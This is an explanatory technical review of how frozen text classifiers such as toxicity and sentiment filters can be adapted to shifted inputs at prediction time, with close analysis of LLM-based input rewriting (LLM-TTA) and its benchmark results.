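# Adapting text classifiers to unseen inputs at prediction time, without retraining

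## Why text classifiers fail on new inputs, and what can be changed without retraining

A text classifier is a program that assigns text to one of several categories. Examples include spam filters, toxicity filters on comment pages and tools that sort product reviews into positive and negative. Most current classifiers build on a language model, a neural network that has learned general patterns of language from a very large body of text. A developer either trains that network further on labelled examples of the task or describes the task to it in writing.

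A text classifier's labelled training examples come from a particular source, such as one website over a few years, and are labelled under one set of rules. Once in use, the classifier also receives texts from elsewhere. Texts that resemble the training data are called in-distribution inputs, and texts that differ from it systematically are called out-of-distribution inputs. Accuracy on out-of-distribution inputs is usually lower, and sometimes no better than guessing. Labelling some of the new texts and retraining is the obvious fix, but it takes money and time, and a customer who rents the model through a query interface cannot do it. This has led to interest in methods that make adjustments at prediction time and leave the trained model unchanged, or nearly so. A trained model whose weights (the numbers set during training) do not change after deployment is called a frozen classifier.

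### What a classifier computes

A classifier takes an input text $x$ and returns a probability $p(y \mid x)$ for each class $y$. The probabilities add up to one, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest probability. A toxicity filter might return 0.93 for "benign" and 0.07 for "toxic".

The most traditional text classifier is a fine-tuned encoder such as BERT, which Google released in 2018. BERT turns a text into a list of numbers. A small final layer converts that list into one score per class, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. Fine-tuning uses labelled examples to adjust the network's weights. The class list becomes part of the network, so a BERT model trained on "toxic" and "benign" has no input for a revised definition of "toxic".

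A prompted large language model keeps its general-purpose weights and receives the task as text. O'Brien, Ng and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Black-box Robustness with In-Context Rewriting*, gave Falcon-7b an instruction to return 0 or 1, sixteen labelled comments and then the new comment, and mapped the digit it generated back to a class. One way to get probabilities is to look up how much probability the model puts on each label before it generates anything. Another is to ask the model for them, as *General Decision Models* (2026) does with a prompt for a structured reply that gives every option a number between 0 and 1. Probabilities taken from the labels are known to change with the wording of the labels and the order of the options, a weakness that the *AnyJev Technical Report* (2026) sets out to correct.

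A typed decision model returns probabilities over options supplied by the caller and generates no text. The best-known one is Jev, which TypeSafe released on 15 September 2026. The caller sends a text, a question and a list of allowed answers, and may attach a description to each answer. A prompted language model can be used in much the same way. *What Can't Jev Decide?* (2026) compares Jev with several models, including five unmodified Qwen models that serve the same interface through the scores of the option letters. Tang and Zheng (2026), in *Typed Decision Models*, reviewed 28 papers from the first nine days after Jev's release and found no accuracy advantage from the typed readout itself. Jev's clearest gains were in speed and cost. Tang and Zheng acknowledge that nine days of evidence about one hosted model is limited, but nothing in it suggests that the typed form protects a classifier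 against unfamiliar text.

Three measurements recur in this field. Accuracy is the share of inputs for which the predicted class is correct. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's stated confidence and its actual accuracy. To compute it, one sorts $n$ predictions into bins by the probability of the predicted class, and in each bin $b$ compares the mean confidence with the share of correct answers:

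$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(b) - \mathrm{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

If a filter is right about 70% of the comments to which it gives a probability near 0.9, that bin has a gap of 0.2. Vendors now sell on this property. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) cites Liquid AI's description of its outputs as calibrated, and TypeSafe's statement that a higher probability should go with a greater chance of being correct. TypeSafe's statement is the weaker promise, since a model can rank its answers perfectly and still overstate every one of them. One also has to use the right number. Jev returns a separate "confidence" score, which *Can JEV Support Clinical Trial Criteria Assessment?* (2026) gives, for $K$ options, as

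$$c = \frac{\max_k p_k - 1/K}{1 - 1/K}$$

With two options and a top probability of 0.75, $c$ is 0.5. Because $c$ is rescaled, this does not mean a 50% chance of being right.

The entropy of a model's prediction, $H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, is high when the model spreads its probability over several classes and low when it is confident. With natural logarithms, a two-class prediction of 0.5 and 0.5 has entropy 0.69, and a prediction of 0.95 and 0.05 has entropy 0.20. Many methods for unlabelled data use entropy because, unlike accuracy and calibration error, it can be computed without correct labels. But a low-entropy prediction can be wrong, as when a filter gives a threatening comment a probability of 0.95 for "benign".

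### Covariate, label and concept shift

Suppose a gaming forum wants to use a toxicity filter that a news site trained on its readers' comments. *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (Xiao and Snoek, 2024), a survey of more than 400 papers, defines the ways the training distribution $p_s$ and the deployment distribution $p_t$ can differ.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the correct label for a given input stays the same, so $p_s(x) \neq p_t(x)$ while $p_s(y \mid x) = p_t(y \mid x)$. The forum's posts are short and full of abbreviations and in-jokes, but its moderators would judge any post the same way the news site would.

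Under label shift (or prevalence shift), the class frequencies change while the text within each class stays the same: $p_s(y) \neq p_t(y)$ while $p_s(x \mid y) = p_t(x \mid y)$. Toxic posts on the forum read like toxic comments on the news site, but they make up a larger share of the total. By Bayes' rule, this changes the right answer for ambiguous texts. Take a phrase that is four times as common in toxic texts as in benign ones. If 8% of comments are toxic, the odds that a comment with this phrase is toxic are $(0.08/0.92) \times 4 \approx 0.35$, a probability of about 26%, and the filter should let it through. If half of all posts are toxic, the odds are 4 to 1 and the probability is 80%. The right decision differs only because of the prior, which is the share of each class that a classifier assumes before reading the input.

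Under concept shift, the distribution of inputs stays the same but their correct labels change, so $p_s(x) = p_t(x)$ while $p_s(y \mid x) \neq p_t(y \mid x)$. The forum tolerates swearing among players but bans mockery of beginners, so "you play like it's your first day" was acceptable on the news site but breaks the forum's rules. Xiao and Snoek add a fourth type, conditional shift, in which the class frequencies stay the same but the texts within a class change. This would happen if the forum had the same share of abuse as the news site, but the abuse was sarcastic instead of openly insulting.

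Real changes in input mix these kinds of shift, and it matters which are present because they can need opposite corrections. Suppose the filter flagged 8% of the news comments and flags 30% of the forum posts. If the forum has more toxic posts, the filter should flag posts more readily. If the filter mistakes slang for abuse, that change would make it worse. The flag rate is consistent with both explanations. Unlabelled posts also can't show that the moderators have different rules, however many there are, because the posts look the same under either set of rules. Xiao and Snoek note that the large majority of adaptation methods deal with covariate shift, which is more convenient to handle.

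### How far accuracy falls

Song, Ojo and Curry (2026), in *Improving OOD Robustness via Background-Aware Test-Time-Augmentation*, measured how much performance drops on new inputs for three fine-tuned models, BERT, T5 (a Google model that writes its label out as text) and Llama 2 (a large language model from Meta). The training data were Amazon product reviews for sentiment (positive, neutral or negative), readers' comments on news articles from Civil Comments for toxicity, and AG News stories for news topics (four classes). A comment counts as toxic when its toxicity score is at least 0.5.

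Most of the test sets come from BOSS, a benchmark introduced in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023). For sentiment, SST-5 contains single sentences from film reviews, SemEval contains tweets, and DynaSent contains sentences that people picked or wrote because sentiment models find them hard. For toxicity, AdvCivil contains deliberately altered Civil Comments, ToxiGen contains GPT-3-generated statements about 13 minority groups, some subtly toxic and some harmless, and ImplicitHate contains tweets, many of which are hateful without using hateful words. For news, O'Brien and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite all 7,600 AG News test stories as social media posts.

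The table shows the accuracies Song and colleagues report before any correction, a few of which differ by about two points between their own tables. The class shares are calculated from the counts in O'Brien and colleagues. The "largest class" column shows the score from always giving the most common answer.

| Test set | Texts | Largest class | T5 | BERT | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon (in-distribution) | 38,904 | 84.5% | 90.11% | 90.38% | 97.15% |
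| SST-5 | 1,072 | 37.3% | 76.12% | 68.47% | 74.16% |
| DynaSent | 4,320 | 33.3% | 47.73% | 42.71% | 42.73% |
| SemEval | 20,624 | 50.1% | 50.07% | 44.97% | 39.21% |
| Civil Comments (in-distribution) | 97,320 | 92.0% | 90.57% | 88.46% | 97.71% |
| ToxiGen | 944 | 57.6% | 65.78% | 66.74% | 65.57% |
| AdvCivil | 824 | 81.6% | 46.97% | 30.46% | 27.67% |
| ImplicitHate | 21,480 | 61.9% | 63.93% | 64.53% | 67.69% |
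| AG News as posts | 7,600 | 25.0% | 89.01% | 88.57% | 86.80% |

T5 loses 14 points on film reviews, 40 on tweets and 42 on DynaSent. On SemEval it only matches the rule that ignores the text, and BERT and Llama 2 do worse than the rule. Llama 2 has by far the best in-distribution scores but little or no advantage on most of the shifted sets. Yuan and colleagues found the same pattern more generally. On sentiment, out-of-distribution accuracy rises with in-distribution accuracy, but more slowly, so the gap widens as models improve. None of the five training methods they tried for making models robust was a significant improvement on ordinary fine-tuning.

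Song and colleagues attribute these failures to "background features": length, register, sentence structure and other traits that happened to go with a label in the training data but don't elsewhere. That is plausible for ToxiGen and ImplicitHate, which often lack the crude vocabulary that marks much online abuse. The AG News posts test the explanation more cleanly, because each post has a counterpart with the same content in a different style. Good models score above 90% on the original stories, and these three still score 87 to 89% on the posts. Changing only the style therefore lowers accuracy slightly there, although topic is easy to recognise and the tweets GPT-3.5 writes are tamer than real ones.

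The gaps are also somewhat inflated, because Yuan and colleagues chose their shifted datasets partly for the size of the drop. A T5 model that they trained on Amazon reviews was still 89% accurate on Yelp reviews, 93% on IMDb film reviews and 96% on another set of product reviews, though the last two had only two classes. Labelling differences also add to the drops. "Neutral" means three stars out of five on Amazon and the middle fifth of a continuous score in SST-5, so some of what looks like covariate shift is concept shift that the benchmark's creators introduced.

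Even the in-distribution results for toxicity are odd, because a rule that calls every comment benign would score 92.0% on Civil Comments, more than T5 or BERT. Yuan and colleagues balanced the classes in their training data, and a model trained on equal shares will overpredict toxicity on a test set where only 8% of comments are toxic. This is label shift within a single website, and it probably explains much of the shortfall. The all-benign rule is useless as a filter despite its high accuracy.

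### Below chance on AdvCivil

BERT classifies only 30.46% of AdvCivil correctly, while random guessing would get about half of a two-class set right. Yuan and colleagues built the set by running an automatic attack on Civil Comments that inserted typos and distracting sentences, with a model in the loop. Three people then removed texts whose label no longer fitted or whose meaning had broken. An attack of this kind tries many edits and looks for those that change the model's answer. With two classes, changing a correct answer always produces the wrong one, so the attacked model would score zero on a set made up only of successful attacks. Other models share some of its weaknesses, so their scores fall somewhere between zero and normal. Accuracy on such a set can be below chance because the texts are a sample of the model's failures.

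AdvCivil scores are hard to interpret because 672 of the 824 texts are toxic. BERT classified 251 texts correctly, so it caught between 99 and 251 of the toxic ones (15% to 37%), depending on how many of the 152 benign texts it got right. A rule that calls everything toxic would score 82%. In runs where O'Brien and colleagues gave it rewritten inputs, Falcon-7b scored 77 to 80% on AdvCivil and 18 to 19% on Civil Comments, roughly what one would expect from a model that calls nearly everything toxic. A good score on AdvCivil is therefore weak evidence of resistance to attack unless the score on ordinary comments is reported with it.

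Reversing every one of BERT's answers on AdvCivil would score almost 70%, but without labels there is no way to know that reversal would help, and the texts show little sign of the problem. Yuan and colleagues compared datasets by the similarity of their average embeddings (numerical summaries of meaning), on a scale where 100 is identical. AdvCivil scores 95 against Civil Comments. IMDb scores only 37 against Amazon, yet T5 classifies it with 93% accuracy. A monitor based on this measure would therefore flag IMDb and miss AdvCivil.

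### The input, the prompt, the probabilities and the weights

Between the arrival of a text and the final answer there are four places to intervene without retraining.

One option is to change the input. For the gaming forum, an auxiliary language model (the rewriter) would turn a clipped, slangy post into something closer to a news comment, which the frozen filter would then classify. A common extension is test-time augmentation, in which a frozen model classifies several altered versions of an input and the answers are combined. These methods require only query access, so they work with any of the three kinds of classifier. They assume covariate shift, and there is a risk that the rewriter removes the insult. In tests by O'Brien and colleagues, rewriting raised BERT's out-of-distribution accuracy by 4.48 points on average.

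If a classifier takes a prompt, one can change it. The forum's rules go into a language model's instructions or a typed decision model's option descriptions, perhaps with a few examples. This is the natural way to handle concept shift, because a person who knows the new rules supplies them. A fine-tuned BERT classifier has no prompt in which to put the rules.

One can correct the output probabilities. For label shift, the correction multiplies each class's probability by the ratio of its new frequency to its old one, then rescales the results to add up to one. For the ambiguous phrase above, 0.26 for "toxic" becomes $0.26 \times 0.5/0.08 \approx 1.63$, and 0.74 for "benign" becomes $0.74 \times 0.5/0.92 \approx 0.40$. After rescaling, the probability of "toxic" is 0.80, which agrees with Bayes' rule. This method requires the model's probabilities, not just its predicted label, and an estimate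 of the new class frequencies.

Test-time adaptation, in the narrow sense, changes a small part of a model's weights or its internal state during deployment, usually using unlabelled inputs. The best-known method, Tent, adjusts only the normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside the network, to lower the entropy of the predictions. This requires a copy of the model that one can modify, which rules out hosted services.

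Xiao and Snoek divide the field slightly differently, by whether a method adapts the model, the inference, the normalisation, the sample or the prompt. They use "sample" to mean the input, and their first three categories all concern the inside of the network. They have no separate category for correcting the output probabilities, perhaps because they mainly survey work on images.

Methods also differ in how much data they need and how long their effects last. Rewriting a post requires only that post. It is a form of instance-adaptive inference, which treats each input differently at prediction time by altering it or spending more computation on it. Estimating how common toxic posts are on the forum requires a stream of posts. A weight update can persist after the inputs that prompted it, so the prediction for the thousandth post can depend on the 999 before it. *A Survey on Self-Improving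 Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes episodic methods from continual ones by whether their effects persist. It also distinguishes methods that change a model's state from those that only spend more computation.

These distinctions are independent of the four places. A weight update can be discarded after one input, and a prompt can grow permanently as moderators add flagged examples. Persistence is the distinction that matters in practice. With a persistent method, the same post can get different answers on different days, and a moderator who has to justify a removal can reproduce the decision only from a saved copy of the model as it was at the time. Mistakes can also compound, because a model that trains on its own wrong answers becomes more confident in them. Xiao and Snoek list other conditions under which weight updates fail or do harm: very small batches,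 mixtures of several distributions, distributions that keep changing, and malicious inputs.

### "TTA", and what counts as retraining

The abbreviation "TTA" stands for both test-time augmentation and test-time adaptation, and papers often don't say that it has two meanings. O'Brien and colleagues use it for augmentation with frozen weights, while Niu and colleagues use it for adaptation. Song and colleagues criticize the ambiguity but keep "TTA" in the name of their own method. The full terms also partly overlap. Xiao and Snoek's survey counts methods that alter the sample and leave the model fixed as test-time adaptation, so rewriting a forum post is adaptation under their definition but augmentation in O'Brien and colleagues' paper.

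"Without retraining" is just as loose. The phrase is plainly true if the weights stay frozen, but Tent computes gradients and updates weights, which is training by any ordinary definition, only without labels. Niu and colleagues count an improvement as test-time learning if it takes effect within the running deployment, and as training if it arrives only through a separate offline step, such as fine-tuning on stored inputs. By that rule, a developer who fine-tunes a filter every night is retraining it, but a filter that updates its own weights after every post for a year has never been retrained. The rule is workable, but a regulator or customer who asks whether the model is still the one they approved would be unlikely to accept it.

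Some methods also require changes to the original training. Test-time training, for example, trains the network on a second, label-free task alongside the main one, then uses that second task to adapt the network at prediction time. An organisation with a finished classifier would have to retrain it to use this method. Xiao and Snoek call methods that work with any finished model, such as Tent, "preparation-agnostic".

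Adapting a classifier without retraining can still require labelled data. To save computation, O'Brien and colleagues rewrite only the inputs on which the classifier's entropy is above a threshold, which they set using labelled in-distribution data. Their style-matching prompt also contains examples from the training distribution, which a company that rents its classifier may never have had.

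## Rewriting each input to look like the training data: LLM-TTA

### Changing words at random

The simplest way to make several versions of a text is to change words at random. Lu, Shanmugam and colleagues tried this in *Improved Text Classification via Test-Time Augmentation* (2022) with DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT that was 92.3% accurate on their Civil Comments test set. They inserted, deleted or replaced one random word in a comment, ran the frozen classifier on the original and the altered copies, and averaged the class scores.

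Using a single altered copy made more correct predictions wrong than it corrected, and averaging the predictions for the copy and the original gave no significant gain. With four copies, all nine kinds of word edit raised accuracy by 0.6 to 0.9 points. Sixteen copies, made with four kinds of edit, raised it by 0.8 to 1.0 points. Random changes to single letters consistently failed to help, probably because a changed letter can turn a word into an unrelated one.

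Lu and colleagues attribute the gain from combining four harmful edits to how often the copies agree. Of the comments that at least one of two copies corrected, both corrected about 51%, but of those that at least one spoiled, both spoiled only 23%. Repairs tend to recur across copies more than damage does, so averaging keeps more of the repairs.

Test-time augmentation works best against mistakes that depend on a text's exact wording. If a classifier misjudges a whole style of writing, a copy with one word changed is still in that style and usually gets the same wrong answer. On O'Brien and colleagues' out-of-distribution test sets, random word insertion lowered BERT's average accuracy by 0.29 points, and random substitution lowered it by 0.53. They used a harsher setting than Lu and colleagues, with up to ten changed words per text. Translating each text into German and back, which rephrases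 whole sentences, raised accuracy by 2.85 points.

### Four rewrites and one combined answer

O'Brien and colleagues then replaced the random edits with rewrites by a language model and called the method LLM-TTA. They used Stable Beluga 2-7B, a seven-billion-weight version of Llama 2 with extra training in following instructions. The paper appeared in 2024 and its models date from 2023 or earlier. Current rewriters are much stronger, so the paper is best read as the starting point for this line of work.

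For each new text, the system builds a prompt with 16 texts from the training data and asks the rewriter to paraphrase the new text as if it were one of them. The prompt also allows the rewriter to change details "if necessary". O'Brien and colleagues call this in-context rewriting. The 16 examples are shown without labels, but selecting them requires labelled training data because each class supplies an equal number. A simpler variant, plain paraphrasing, leaves out the examples and needs no training data.

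The rewriter returns four versions. The frozen classifier processes the original $x_0$ and the rewrites $x_1, \dots, x_4$ separately, and a fixed rule combines the five results. For BERT, the rule averages the probabilities and picks the class with the highest average:

$$\bar p(y) = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=0}^{4} p(y \mid x_i)$$

T5 and Falcon-7b generate a label as text, so for them the rule is a majority vote.

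Suppose a BERT classifier trained on Amazon reviews receives a sentence from a film review, "A film that confuses loudness with feeling." The rewrites and probabilities below are invented.

| Text | Positive | Neutral | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| A film that confuses loudness with feeling. (original) | 0.56 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| Very loud movie with no heart. Not worth the money. | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.70 |
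| A loud movie that tries hard to be emotional. | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| Disappointed. All noise and no feeling. | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.85 |
| Loud movie, and so much feeling in it! | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Average | 0.386 | 0.124 | 0.490 |

BERT wrongly classifies the original text as "positive". Averaging corrects this because two of the rewrites state the complaint in the plain words of a product review, and BERT classifies both with high confidence. A majority vote would have kept the wrong answer, since "positive" wins three of the five texts, one of them by only 0.42 to 0.40. Unlike voting, averaging takes confidence into account, which is a disadvantage when the confident prediction is wrong. The last rewrite reverses the meaning of the sentence, and if BERT had given it 0.99 for "positive", the averages for the two classes would have been much closer.

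### Measured gains

The test sets are the seven out-of-distribution sets on which BERT and T5 lost accuracy earlier. The table shows average accuracy over the out-of-distribution sets for each task, and accuracy on the in-distribution set with and without in-context rewriting. O'Brien and colleagues ran the out-of-distribution tests with four random seeds, and the standard deviations were 0.5 points or less. They ran the in-distribution tests once.

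| Classifier and task | Out-of-distribution, original only | Plain paraphrase | In-context rewriting | In-distribution, original only | In-context rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, sentiment | 52.05% | 55.24% | 57.17% | 90.38% | 90.85% |
| BERT, toxicity | 53.88% | 64.67% | 61.06% | 88.46% | 91.45% |
| BERT, news | 88.57% | 88.97% | 89.72% | 94.43% | 93.53% |
| T5, sentiment | 58.09% | 59.01% | 59.75% | 90.12% | 90.78% |
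| T5, toxicity | 58.83% | 67.20% | 63.83% | 90.57% | 91.87% |
| T5, news | 88.99% | 89.98% | 90.30% | 94.87% | 91.99% |
| Falcon, sentiment | 46.77% | 45.15% | 43.79% | 90.49% | 90.35% |
| Falcon, toxicity | 59.11% | 58.90% | 58.11% | 17.01% | 19.00% |
| Falcon, news | 25.86% | 27.50% | 27.82% | 30.25% | 29.47% |

In-context rewriting raises BERT's out-of-distribution accuracy by 5.12 points on sentiment, 7.18 on toxicity and 1.15 on news. The sentiment gain is the most convincing, because accuracy rises by between 4 and 5.5 points on all three test sets. But BERT's accuracy falls from 90% on Amazon reviews to 52% elsewhere, and rewriting recovers only about an eighth of the loss. On the SemEval tweets, BERT reaches 49%, slightly less than it would score by always giving the most common answer.

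The toxicity gain comes almost entirely from one small test set, AdvCivil, which contains 824 comments altered by an automatic attack. BERT's score rises from 30.50% to 50.73% on AdvCivil, falls by 0.9 points on ToxiGen and rises by 1.2 on ImplicitHate. These figures come from a breakdown by test set, whose averages differ slightly from those in the table. The average gives each set equal weight, although ImplicitHate has 26 times as many texts as AdvCivil. If every text counts equally, the gain is about 1.8 points.

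On AdvCivil, plain paraphrasing reaches 61.29% and translation into German and back reaches 54.61%, both better than in-context rewriting, so matching the style of the training data can't explain the improvement there either. Rewriting a comment in any style is likely to remove the typos that the attack inserted.

For news, the in-distribution columns matter more. T5 gains 1.31 points on the social media posts but loses 2.88 on ordinary news stories. On a mixture of the two, rewriting everything would help overall only if more than about 69% of the texts were posts. Whoever runs the classifier wouldn't know that share without labelled data or a reliable way to tell the two kinds apart.

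Most of the improvement comes from the first two rewrites, so the method doesn't need four. When O'Brien and colleagues retrained BERT on between 5% and 80% of the training data, the gain from rewriting was similar throughout.

### Whether the rewrites resemble the training data

The idea behind in-context rewriting is that a classifier does well on texts like its training data, so each input should be rewritten to resemble that data. O'Brien and colleagues checked whether the rewrites do resemble it by comparing the average embeddings of the Amazon reviews, the SST-5 film sentences and the rewritten film sentences. The similarity between film sentences and Amazon reviews rose from 0.3285 to 0.3445 after rewriting. In a plot of the embeddings, the rewrites are still among the original film sentences.

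So the rewrites barely move towards the training data by this measure, yet BERT's accuracy on SST-5 rises by 5.5 points. The measure may be a poor guide to accuracy, as Yuan and colleagues' similarity scores were. Or the rewriter may help in a different way, by making a sentence's attitude more explicit. "All noise and no feeling" is easier to classify than an ironic sentence, in any style. If so, the rewriter does part of the sentiment analysis. The examples still help, because in-context rewriting beats plain paraphrasing on sentiment by about two points for BERT.

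Stronger rewriting models have not improved the original in-context rewriting method, which suggests that the rewriter's understanding is not the main source of the gains. Song and colleagues reran the method with several models. BERT's mean gain over the three tasks was 4.0 points with Stable Beluga 2, close to the original result, but 2.7 points with Qwen-2.5-7B and 2.1 with Llama-3.1-8B. With GPT-4o, a far more capable model, BERT's average over the seven out-of-distribution sets went from 57.93% to 58.08%. They attribute this to the prompt, which lets the rewriter change details, and their own method uses a prompt that forbids changes of meaning.

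### The effect on a toxicity filter

A toxicity filter can flag harmless comments or miss toxic ones, and overall accuracy combines both kinds of mistake. When O'Brien and colleagues counted BERT's changed answers by class, they found that in-context rewriting helped only on non-toxic texts. On toxic texts, it did not correct more answers than it spoiled.

The filter raises fewer false alarms, but it misses at least as many toxic comments as before, and catching those is its purpose. A shift towards predicting "benign" would also explain why in-distribution accuracy on Civil Comments rises by 2.99 points. Benign comments outnumber toxic ones there by 11.5 to 1, so such a shift can raise accuracy even if BERT misses more toxic comments. Rewriting may partly be a compute-intensive way to correct the prior that BERT learned from its balanced training data.

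The count pools all out-of-distribution texts, and 92% of them come from ImplicitHate, so it mostly describes that dataset. The result for AdvCivil must be different. BERT originally caught at most 37% of AdvCivil's toxic texts. After plain paraphrasing, it classified 505 of the 824 texts correctly. Only 152 of the texts are benign, so it must have caught at least 353 of the 672 toxic ones, or 53%. Rewriting helps a filter catch abuse disguised with typos and padding, but it doesn't seem to help with hostility expressed in ordinary words.

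The misses may happen because a language model trained to be polite softens an insult while paraphrasing it, and the classifier then correctly labels the paraphrase harmless. Song and colleagues' GPT-4o results fit this explanation. On ToxiGen, where 57.6% of the texts are benign, in-context rewriting with GPT-4o lowered BERT's accuracy from 66.74% to 58.37%, and brought T5's to 58.47% and Llama 2's to 58.05%. All three are within a point of the accuracy a classifier would get by labeling every text benign. The accuracy figures alone can't prove that the rewriting removed the hostility, but otherwise it would be a strange coincidence.

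### Larger classifiers

Falcon-7b, the only prompted language model among the classifiers, lost 0.67 points on average with in-context rewriting. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that the method is unlikely to help people who use large language models as classifiers. But the average includes two tasks, news and toxicity, on which Falcon barely worked as a classifier. Its 25.86% on news is about what guessing would give with four equal classes, and its scores on AdvCivil and Civil Comments are what a model would get by calling nearly everything toxic. On sentiment, the only task where it worked as a classifier, it lost 2.98 points.

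A follow-up experiment on model size has the same problem. O'Brien and colleagues tested three sizes of Pythia, a family of models that differ only in their number of weights, and found no clear relation between size and the benefit of rewriting. But two of the three sizes scored 57.63% on ToxiGen, which is what a classifier would score by labeling every text benign, and all three scored about 25% on the news posts. We can't learn much about rewriting from a classifier that gives every text the same answer.

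Song and colleagues provide a fairer test, because they used a fine-tuned Llama 2 that reached 97% on both in-distribution sets, for sentiment and toxicity. Its average over the seven out-of-distribution sets was 58.03% both before and after in-context rewriting by Stable Beluga 2. It gained 7 points on AdvCivil and 3 on news posts but lost 4 each on SST-5 and ToxiGen. This supports O'Brien and colleagues' conclusion better than their own Falcon results do, at least for this recipe. Rephrasing can still help larger models in other settings. *Test-Time Augmentation for LLMs* (Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler, 2026) reports an average gain of 1.80 points from voting over paraphrases with a 2025 model.

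### Rewriting only the uncertain inputs

Generating four rewrites per input is slow. Song and colleagues measured 2.2 seconds per text for short film sentences with Llama-3.1-8B and 5.0 seconds for AdvCivil comments with Qwen-2.5-7B. At five seconds per post, a system that handles one post at a time can process about 17,000 a day. Much of that work is wasted because most rewrites don't change the classifier's answer.

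O'Brien and colleagues therefore tested entropy-based selective augmentation. The system first computes the entropy $H$ of the classifier's prediction on the original text. If $H$ is at or above a threshold $e$, the rewriter produces its four versions and the system combines the five predictions. Otherwise the system keeps the original prediction. In the film example, the original's probabilities of 0.56, 0.14 and 0.30 have an entropy of 0.96, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three classes, so almost any sensible threshold would trigger a rewrite. A prediction of 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02 has an entropy of 0.23 and probably would not.

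The threshold comes from labelled in-distribution data. For each candidate threshold, one measures the accuracy $a$ and the share of texts rewritten $r$, and chooses the threshold with the highest score:

$$S = (1+\beta^2)\,\frac{a\,(1-r)}{\beta^2 a + (1-r)}, \qquad \beta = \frac{1}{500}$$

The formula has the same form as the F-score, a standard way of balancing two quantities, with $\beta$ setting their relative importance. Here $\beta$ is so small that, in practice, the rule picks whichever threshold gives the best in-distribution accuracy and almost ignores how many texts are rewritten. At an accuracy of 90%, going from rewriting nothing to rewriting half of all texts lowers $S$ by about 0.000003, while one more correct answer among the 38,904 Amazon reviews raises it by about 0.00003.

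That probably explains why the share of rewritten texts differs so much between tasks. On the out-of-distribution sets, the chosen thresholds sent 56.53% of sentiment texts, 66.50% of toxicity texts and 3.76% of news posts to the rewriter. Rewriting lowers BERT's accuracy on ordinary news stories, so the best threshold for those stories allows almost no rewriting, even of the posts that would benefit from it. The reported average of 57.74% of rewrites avoided is high largely because so few news posts are rewritten. The share avoided is 43% on sentiment and 34% on toxicity.

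The accuracy lost by rewriting selectively also varies. On sentiment, BERT's accuracy is 56.38% with selective rewriting and 57.17% with full rewriting, so selective rewriting keeps 4.33 of the 5.12 points gained. On news, it keeps about half of the small gain while rewriting fewer than one post in 25. On toxicity, accuracy drops from 61.06% with full rewriting to 58.33% with selective rewriting, which keeps 4.45 of 7.18 points. Rewriting the same share of texts (66.5%) at random would be expected to keep about 4.8 points, so entropy does no better than chance on toxicity, though it is a useful guide on sentiment and news.

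The likely reason is again AdvCivil, which supplies most of the toxicity gain. Its altered comments can make a classifier confidently wrong, and selective rewriting skips texts the classifier is confident about. The method depends on the classifier being uncertain when it is wrong, and the threshold is set on data where this is more likely. An operator who expects hostile users would do better to rewrite every text, or to choose texts by another signal, such as unusual spelling.

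### Letting the rewriter classify

If every text has to go through a large language model anyway, the model could classify it directly. This would also take less computation, because a label is only a few words long, while four rewrites are four full texts. O'Brien and colleagues concede that using the language model directly may be practical in some settings. They gave Stable Beluga 2 the same prompts as Falcon and compared it with BERT on each test set.

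| Test set | BERT alone | BERT with in-context rewriting | Stable Beluga 2 as classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon (in-distribution) | 90.38% | 90.85% | 86.53% |
| SST-5 | 68.47% | 73.97% | 61.66% |
| SemEval | 44.98% | 49.05% | 40.99% |
| DynaSent | 42.71% | 47.71% | 49.24% |
| Civil Comments (in-distribution) | 88.46% | 91.45% | 76.32% |
| AdvCivil | 30.50% | 50.73% | 72.57% |
| ToxiGen | 66.70% | 65.78% | 82.63% |
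| ImplicitHate | 64.54% | 65.74% | 60.07% |
| AG News (in-distribution) | 94.83% | 93.53% | 81.39% |
| AG News as posts | 88.57% | 89.75% | 80.50% |

On news and most of the sentiment sets, BERT with rewritten inputs is more accurate than Stable Beluga 2 used directly, by up to 12 points. This is the best evidence for LLM-TTA, because it shows that a model can be useful for rewriting even when it is the weaker classifier. On toxicity, Stable Beluga 2 is the better classifier. It averages 71.76% on the three out-of-distribution sets, more than BERT or T5 reaches with either kind of rewriting. The difference is clearest on ToxiGen, where Stable Beluga 2 classifies 82.63% of the statements correctly, but BERT stays at about 66% when Stable Beluga 2 only rewrites them. Rewriting doesn't give BERT the other model's ability to recognize what makes the statements hostile.

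Stable Beluga 2 still isn't a good toxicity filter. Its 76.32% accuracy on Civil Comments means about 23,000 errors. The dataset has only 7,777 toxic comments, so at least 15,000 of those errors must be benign comments flagged as toxic, or about one in six benign comments. A site with mostly ordinary traffic would be worse off with it than with BERT alone. Its 72.57% accuracy on AdvCivil is also below the 82% achieved by labeling every comment toxic.

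These numbers are for a small model from 2023, and results depend on which language model is used and what the labels mean. In *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (2025), most prompted models matched or beat a fine-tuned BERT-like model on sentiment, the reverse of Stable Beluga 2's results on the film sentences and tweets. The fine-tuned model still beat most of them on topic and genre, where the categories follow specific written guidelines. For hate speech, *xList-Hate* (2026) reports that encoders such as BERT do well on the kind of data they were trained on. On other data, they are less robust than fine-tuned language models and often no better than a language model prompted with a checklist. Training also improves language models that classify text directly. In *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026), a language model trained on other hate-speech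 datasets scored 78.4 on one it had never seen, against 59.8 for the same task with a prompt alone.

The usual argument for keeping a small classifier is cost. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) reports that fine-tuned encoders have one to two orders of magnitude lower cost and latency than prompted language models, with competitive and often better accuracy. *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection* (2026) makes the same case for moderation systems that have to score every post. Rewriting every input with a language model removes this advantage. The combined system costs more than classifying with the language model alone, so it is only worth using if it is more accurate.

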